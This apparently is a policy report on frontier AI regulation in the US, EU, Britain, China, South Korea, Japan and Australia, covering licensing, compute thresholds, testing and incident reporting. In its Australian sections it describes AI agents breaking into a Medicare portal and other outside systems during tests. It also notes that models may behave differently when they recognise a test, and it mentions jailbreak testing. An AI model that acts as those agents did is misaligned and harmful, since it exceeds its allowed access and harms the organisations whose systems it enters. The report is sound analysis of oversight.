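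That example supports an agreement better than it supports the bill's timetable. Reagan and Gorbachev gave up missiles together, under a treaty with inspections, while the bill would pause American work before China had agreed to anything. A pause would make an American offer more believable, as Sanders could fairly reply, but it would also leave Washington with less to bargain with.

The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in early January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, has urged her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress. President Trump would almost certainly veto both.

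### Whether an authority could run the system well

The science of testing is the weakest part of the case for licensing. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but when testers find no danger, they may only have used poor prompts. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. A licence based on such weak evidence might make the public less careful than it would be without one.

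Supporters reply that uncertainty is a reason to wait. They say a developer shouldn't release a model without good evidence that it is safe, and that a nuclear regulator would take the same view of an untried reactor. They add that some requirements don't depend on the new science, since an inspector can check whether the weights are well guarded and whether the off switch works. Requiring evidence of safety makes sense for the narrow dangers that testers know how to look for. But if regulators required it for every possible danger, they would have to refuse every model, because no developer can prove that a general-purpose system is harmless. Anyone who argues for that broader requirement should say openly that licensing would work as a ban until the science improves.

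A licence could also entrench the largest firms, because a challenger may run out of money while it waits for approval. Critics suspected that Altman wanted this when he asked for licensing in 2023. Hawley has the same worry about the companies' current proposals, and he said "no, no, no" to the idea of letting them help write the rules.

Supporters of licensing usually propose exempting small developers and having the government pay for the tests. They also point out that training a frontier model is already so expensive that the licence would be a minor barrier. But a company close to competing with the leaders would still be at a disadvantage, especially if the evidence costs as much as NuScale's did. The Sanders–Casar pause would be worse for such a company than an ordinary licence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could go on selling models they had already released, while a rival with an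 unfinished model above 10²⁵ operations would have nothing new to sell. The sponsors of the pause can say that it is temporary and that it also stops the leaders from pulling further ahead.

Officials who can refuse permission can use that power to punish political enemies. An official could approve one company's model in a week and delay another's for months, and a judge might struggle to tell whether the delay came from malice or caution. The danger is greater under the Sanders–Casar bill because the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, and President Trump would choose the first secretary.

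Supporters reply that the government already has this kind of power in a worse form. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A licensing statute could provide written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, which an improvised order doesn't have to include. The reply is fair if the statute also rules out improvised orders, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act tries to do. Otherwise, a hostile administration would have two ways to stop a company it disliked.

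Compute thresholds also become outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations after roughly 27 months, or after about 17 months at the fastest rate in the range. A fixed threshold would therefore miss dangerous models within a few years, while still covering large but unremarkable ones.

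The Sanders–Casar bill addresses this by having the secretary adjust its threshold every year. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for proposals to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, which might reveal a large undeclared training run. Officials can also add capability tests to the trigger, though those work only once a model exists. But a threshold that keeps falling brings in more developers every year, until the authority is supervising university laboratories and small companies as well as frontier developers. Licensing by compute could control a handful of companies for several years, but the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar want would eventually have to apply to anyone with a moderately large cluster of chips.

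## How the European Union's statute works

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, two years before developers asked for help slowing down. Its rules for general-purpose models mostly require reporting, and developers don't need permission to release a model. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand information, run its own tests and have a model taken off the European market. No US state law gives officials the power to remove a model from the market, and the FRONTIER Act would do so only in an emergency.

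### One model's path through the Act

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market. If an American company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sold access to it in Europe, the model would have used thirty times that much computation. The threshold is meant to catch the most advanced models of the day, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It is a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can adjust it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the statute. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the number of users.

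Article 52 gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity months ahead, so the Commission may hear of a large training run before it is finished, possibly before it starts. The company can argue that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the company must show this from the model's capabilities. The Commission may reject the argument.

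Articles 53 and 54 set out the duties of every developer of general-purpose AI models. Developers must write technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Article 55 imposes the heavier duties. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. It can then release the model, even if the Commission has not read any of the paperwork.

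These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves open which risks a company should test for, who should do the testing, and how soon "without undue delay" is. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, specifies all three. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks later than the Act required and only three weeks before the duties began.

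The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is for models with systemic risk, and under it the company in the example would:

1. Write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, setting out in advance how much risk it will accept.
2. Test the model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.
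3. Bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for evaluators and can't find any.
4. Give the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report on the model's risks by the time of release.
5. Report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model has a five-day limit.

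Under the chapter, signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must reduce them before continuing. Unlike most of what governments have asked for in 2026, this promise covers training, although each company writes its own test of acceptability and applies it to itself.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed the full Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

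Signing the Code does not change a company's duties under Article 55, so Meta, which refused, owes the same duties as OpenAI, which signed. Signing does change how a company proves that it has met them. A signatory can point to the Code, while a company outside it has to show the Commission another adequate method. The Commission has indicated that companies outside the Code can expect more questions, and Article 101 requires it to take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signatories are not immune from enforcement. A signatory that broke its promise on unacceptable risks would not automatically have broken the law, but it would have lost its easiest way to prove compliance.

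### The Commission's powers

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access, which can include source code. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since August 10, governs the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the developer's right to see the file.

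A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also vote by simple majority to send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, which allows the AI Office to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The statute's strongest powers are in Article 93, under which the Commission may "request" that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). A company that ignores such a request can be fined. Oddly, the condition for requesting risk reduction is stricter than the condition for requesting a withdrawal, which is the harsher measure. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate".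 A court would probably still expect good evidence before upholding a withdrawal.

Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, withholding information, refusing access to a model or defying a request under Article 93. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

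### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Euractiv had already reported the requests by then in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

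Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms were among the recipients. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

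The Commission took a harder tone in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

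In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). "Investigating" may be too strong, because after the office sent both companies a second set of questions on November 6, Virkkunen, in explaining this to reporters in Lisbon, said the Commission could open investigations later (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

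The new questions cover how many incidents there have been, how many took place in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

By early December the Commission had only sent letters and had announced no compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine. Four months is not long for a new regulator, and a rushed case that failed in court would do lasting damage.

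### Training and testing before release

The second set of questions may also be meant to find out whether the Act applies at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models still in research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Constantin reports that lawyers have objected on the same grounds to the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, because the break-ins happened during tests.

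Virkkunen replies that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to the news site Arab48. The text partly supports her. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also notify the Commission when a model is about to cross the threshold, a duty that would make little sense if the law did not apply before launch. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI never meant its agents to reach Hugging Face.

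The easiest reading to defend is that once a developer puts a model on the European market, it must take account of risks from the model's development and may have to show what it did about them earlier. On this reading, the statute does not cover a model that stays in the laboratory, so it could apply to one model in an incident and not to another. ECO attributes the Hugging Face attack to two OpenAI models. If either was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would struggle to describe the test of that model as pre-market research.

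On this reading, the Act contains no power to slow training. Every specific restriction in Article 93 concerns the market. The Commission could make a company fix a risk in a model it already sells, which might include limiting further training of that model. It could not stop the company from training a successor or using an unreleased model to help build it. A developer could also release a model only in the United States and have no obligations to the EU for that model. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the exclusion makes that doubtful unless the developer agrees.

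If a company in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding under Article 93(3). Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research could in principle become enforceable this way, though nobody has tried. Anthropic would have to offer the wait as a commitment, and the commitment would need a link to a model that the Act covers.

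### The EU's answer to the calls for pacing

The Commission gave two somewhat different answers within four days of Amodei's September essay. On September 14, Regnier declined to choose between speeding up and slowing down. He said that the EU favoured innovation that complied with the Act, and that companies had to prove their services were safe. He also said that he knew of no approach from Anthropic, and that the Commission would not hold bilateral talks of that kind anyway (Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*).

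In her annual speech to the European Parliament on September 16, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the heads of the most advanced companies were saying it was time to slow down on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too", she said. She said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts (Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026)). She also promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models, verification, early warning and security (Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026)).

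She openly supported pacing as the head of an institution that can fine the companies concerned, which put her at odds with President Trump. But she offered to help with a voluntary effort and did not propose amending the Act to cover training. No public account of the meeting with the laboratories had appeared by early December.

Some Europeans felt that Amodei was asking for what they already had. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of his September request had been European law since August 2025. This is fair for risk assessment and incident reports, and partly fair for outside evaluation, which the Code requires in most cases, though it doesn't require embedded evaluators. The Act doesn't exempt competitors from antitrust law, and it has nothing like the waiting period or the power over training runs in his November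 outline.

EU heads of government held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on November 13, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as guests. Much of the discussion was about catching up, including money, energy and computing power for European models, and von der Leyen put the investment needed for "tech sovereignty" at €500 billion or more (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). On safety, European Council President António Costa thought experience with the Act would help the EU shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). The leaders will return to the subject on February 5, 2027.

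The two aims don't strictly conflict. Mistral is far enough behind that a rule for the most capable models might never apply to it, and slower progress at the frontier would make it easier for Mistral to catch up. That potential benefit to Mistral also gives American companies a reason to distrust a European proposal to slow them down.

### Staff, standards and the companies' own tests

According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. That would be about four for each company that received safety questions in August, and a single developer can assign more people than that to testing one model.

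The Commission replies that the office doesn't work alone. It has the Scientific Panel, a lead scientific adviser (Alessandro Abate of Oxford), and tools for whistleblowers and others to report breaches, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes. The EU's cybersecurity agency also tests models, and Regnier said that the EU had access to most of the latest ones. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. But the panel's members have other jobs, and advice from professors can't replace engineers who work with a model every day.

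Formal technical standards are another weak point. The Code was meant to serve until European standards bodies wrote something more permanent, but those bodies have been slow, and late standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026. The delay may do less harm for frontier models, because a standard that took three years to agree would describe tests for models that nobody uses any more, and experts can revise a code faster. The main drawback is legal uncertainty, since a company that follows the Code can't be sure a court will agree it has done enough.

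The most serious criticism is that the system relies on companies to test themselves, because Article 55 makes developers responsible for evaluating their own models. Virkkunen told ECO that the Act obliges the makers of very capable models to use outside experts, but that requirement is in the Code. The Act mentions outside testing only in its preamble, as one option, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own staff are enough.

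The Commission accepts part of this criticism. It is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German outlet Heise. The Commission sent companies guidance on outside evaluation along with the August questions, and Virkkunen concedes that evaluating models is getting harder because they have become so advanced. The Commission has had the power to run independent tests since August 2. Its first test of a model that the developer says is safe will show whether the AI Office can find anything the company missed.

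## How Britain, China, South Korea, Japan and Australia have answered

The European Commission can order tests of a frontier model but has few people to run them. British government testers have worked with frontier models since 2023, but no British law requires developers to give them access.

### Britain: testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has voluntary agreements with the main developers that give its staff access to new models before release. The staff measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and try to get around its safeguards. They then tell the developer what they found so that it can fix problems before the model is widely used.

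In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The safeguards were improving, though. Testers needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, but several hours in a later one.

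The company decides how to respond to the findings and can release the model regardless. No British official has a specific power to stop a frontier model because it is dangerous. Regulators can act within their own fields. For example, the data protection authority could order a company to stop misusing personal data, but that would rarely help against an agent that breaks into computers.

In 2026 it became clear that British testers' access to new models also depends on Washington. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. On October 12 the AI minister,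 Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says this testing resumed after the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers, although British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

Narayan acknowledged the weakness, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

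A statute would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not make an American company defy its own government. The company might stay out of the British market until the US government relented. That would at least keep an untested model away from British customers, which the voluntary agreements can't do.

### What ministers offered, and what two committees wanted

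The previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised comprehensive AI legislation. His successor, Andy Burnham, has not introduced any, and the government's AI update of September 7 listed no frontier AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that ministers also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency, and argues that such a power works only with international agreement. Without that agreement, Britain could not turn off a model running on foreign servers, but it could still order a company to stop serving British users.

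A week after the update, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a new AI law. It wanted stricter duties for systems that could do more harm, and an independent regulator able to impose penalties. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, argued that a government that takes a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry will notice the growing risks late (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*).

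Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the human authorities. The bill would also monitor and restrict precursors of such a system. Officials would have to rely on forecasts, as they would under the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill has no government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

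Narayan gave the government's main answer in his October 12 speech. He told developers to listen when their own scientists warn of danger, adding, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026)). Amodei had asked for slower development a month earlier. Narayan's request is milder because it concerns release and leaves each company to judge whether its own controls are adequate.

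Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The plans included possible amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which deals with the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The amendments might cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She warned that any reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, who are the likely victims of such incidents.

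A duty like that would miss some of the worst cases. A hospital can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, while the developer may have a full record of what its agent did. The Australian government learned of a break-in at one of its own websites only because OpenAI told it.

The rest of Narayan's plan was about defence. Two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, and he wanted to extend that work urgently. A central monitoring service had already helped cut the time to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This defensive work will probably do more good in the next year than any bill could, and it doesn't require agreement about how fast AI should advance.

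*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a British government that wanted to lead globally but was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave ministers a much more definite proposal. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers had assured the committee they would not release unsafe models. But the MPs found that the companies used different safety thresholds, and that each judged whether its own systems met them. Outside evaluators had no guaranteed access. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns.

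The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require companies to have their safety claims independently verified. It could also pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

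Separating the testers from the regulator makes sense, because companies will be more willing to show an unreleased model to people who can't punish them. But it only works if the testers pass on what they find. The power to pause training resembles the one in Amodei's November outline. Its reach would be limited, since most frontier training happens outside Britain, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. For other companies, the regulator's real threat would be to bar their models from Britain.

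### China: clearance for public services

China already requires what British ministers have avoided. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have made companies clear a public chatbot with the authorities before they open it. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. The procedure has five steps:

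1. The company works out whether its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A general-purpose chatbot for the public almost always could.
2. It carries out a security assessment, or pays an outside firm to do it. The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers and the company's safety measures.
3. It files the results with the CAC's provincial office, which can ask for changes and try out the service itself. The provincial office then passes the file to the national CAC.
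4. The CAC accepts the filing and the service opens. A company that builds its product on somebody else's filed model usually goes through a simpler local registration.
5. After launch, the company must stop the model from producing illegal content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

A technical document from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, shows what the assessment involves. The company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including incitement against the state, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or trade secrets. It had to put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set of questions that it ought to answer. Without this last limit, a chatbot could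 pass by refusing to discuss anything.

These pass marks are much more precise than anything in the American bills. They are possible because the tests mostly measure what a chatbot says, which an examiner can read and mark. The tests don't measure how well a model can break into a computer or speed up AI research, and nobody has yet agreed on pass marks for those abilities.

A company can't lawfully open a public chatbot in China without a filing, so the filing has much the same effect as a licence, though it isn't formally one in Chinese law. The CAC can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had accepted filings for 346 services.

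The Measures expressly exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very capable model, test it and use it to build the next one without filing anything under these rules. If its agents broke into another company's computers during a test, cybersecurity and criminal law would apply, but the filing rules would not. In effect, China licenses AI services but does not control training. The Chinese state has many informal ways to stop a company, however, and they probably matter more than any clause in the Measures.

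### China's reply to Amodei

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for pacing and for continued restrictions on chip sales to China, a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about his essay. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He said AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that countries should develop it in an open and inclusive way (NDTV Profit, *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*).

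In his quoted remarks, Guo objected to the tone and the rivalry but neither accepted nor refused a common pace. Many outlets nonetheless reported the remarks as a rejection of a slowdown. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was blunter than Guo and called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector".

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had recently called for the country to move faster in building a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The Bulgarian news site Vesti, drawing partly on Bloomberg, reports that he said misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, among other things. According to Vesti, Beijing regulates AI strictly at home but treats the international race as a separate matter and won't accept outside limits on development.

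Amodei asked for China's cooperation on safety while trying to preserve the American lead, which gave China good reason to be suspicious of his plan. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei can answer that an American slowdown is safe only with the restrictions, but Beijing has no reason to find that persuasive. The United States and China agreed later in September to hold a dialogue on AI.

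### South Korea and Japan: statutes with little force

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the American state laws, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its duties on the largest models. Under the government's implementing decree, the model must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

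The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It doesn't need the ministry's approval to release the model. The Act also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea. It sets extra duties for sensitive uses such as health care.

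If the minister finds a breach, he can order the company to stop it or put it right. The maximum Korean fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is about a fiftieth of California's maximum. A developer that skips its risk assessment can be fined only if it then disobeys an order from the minister. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

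The minister's order must also concern a breach of the Act, so the minister would have few grounds to act against a developer who honestly assessed a dangerous model, submitted the results and released it anyway.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, is lighter still. It has no compute threshold, no penalties and no special duties for frontier models. Most of its provisions apply to the government. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted that December. Companies are supposed to cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice. The Act gives no one the power to order a company to withdraw a model or stop training one.

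Japanese ministers wanted their country to be the easiest in the world in which to develop and use AI, so they deliberately relied on existing criminal and sectoral laws to deal with harm.

A developer that doesn't comply with the Japanese Act, like one that breaks a promise under the White House Accord, risks its reputation and its relations with officials, but not a fine. Britain has no AI statute, yet it has probably learned more about unreleased frontier models than Japan's Act requires any company to disclose. The choice between a statute and a voluntary scheme therefore matters less than what happens to a company that refuses.

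Even so, the Korean Act lets officials demand a risk assessment from a covered company that never signed an agreement, a power the British government lacks. If the fine proves too small, the National Assembly can raise it by amending one figure, while the British Parliament would have to write a new law.

South Korea and Japan have not been prominent in the debate over slowing AI development, so their statutes are the best guide to their positions. Both laws are based on the assumption that development should continue at whatever speed the companies choose.

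### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one, was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), it broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

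Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after the Hugging Face attack led the company to search billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10 by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

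OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in late September. He said its direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover what its agent had done and another four to tell anyone. A 72-hour reporting law like New York's would have shortened the second delay and brought the news forward to the middle of August. Only better monitoring during the test could have brought it forward to June.

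The government itself took nine days, which was a third delay. A reporting law would need to name the office that receives the report, and someone there would have to read it the day it arrives.

### The October hearing

A joint committee of the Australian parliament was already holding an inquiry into AI, and on October 6 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney. Sam Altman declined to attend. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology.

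Kwon confirmed that OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", which also reflects badly on the portal's security. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents.

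He said the delay happened because the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but that it now thought it better to give people incomplete information quickly. He admitted that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for when to notify people, and that a law could do this instead (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). "The representatives of society need to make more decisions", he said. Anthropic, which had found no breaches of Australian government systems by its own agents, was also open to a reporting law.

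This admission was useful because the companies had not been required to tell anyone. But mandatory reporting is the easiest kind of regulation for a developer to accept, and neither company had much choice in front of that committee. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to be the main customers of large data centres in Australia that were still awaiting approval.

OpenAI made some changes without waiting for a law. It promised to notify affected organisations immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). It also added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't.

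### The law Australia proposes

Australia had begun moving towards regulation before its government heard about the breach. Two months earlier, in July, Prime Minister Albanese had announced that mandatory AI standards would replace voluntary ones, a change that White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes as a reversal of policy. He argued in his speech *AI in Australia's interests* that Australia "can set the terms" because AI companies need its land and energy.

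A consultation in September proposed requiring companies that train large models in Australia to meet safety baselines and report certain incidents, according to International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). A rule limited to training inside the country would not have covered the Medicare incident unless OpenAI had trained that agent there.

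On October 8 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, explained the government's reasoning, saying that voluntary codes tend to be too weak when companies are under competitive pressure and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. He preferred a law that sets a standard for how a company manages risk and leaves the company to find, test and document the dangers, the Russian technology site iXBT reports. He compared this approach with workplace safety and banking supervision. Charlton has also argued that a government must respond to some frontier risks before it can fully prove them, because by then it may be too late to act.

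Under his approach, a company can have excellent procedures and still reach the wrong conclusion about its model, which is also what the EU's critics complain about. Someone outside the company has to check the model as well as the procedures.

In a letter to Albanese on October 12, the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies. It also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). This condition would work somewhat like a licence for training, though a company could avoid it by training in another country.

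The government announced its plan on November 10. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

1. keep security controls in place through every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
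3. allow independent evaluation;
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly;
5. maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
6. adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models. By early December the government had not published a draft bill, compute threshold or start date. In September Charlton expected to introduce a bill before the end of the year, but Albanese now plans to introduce it in 2027.

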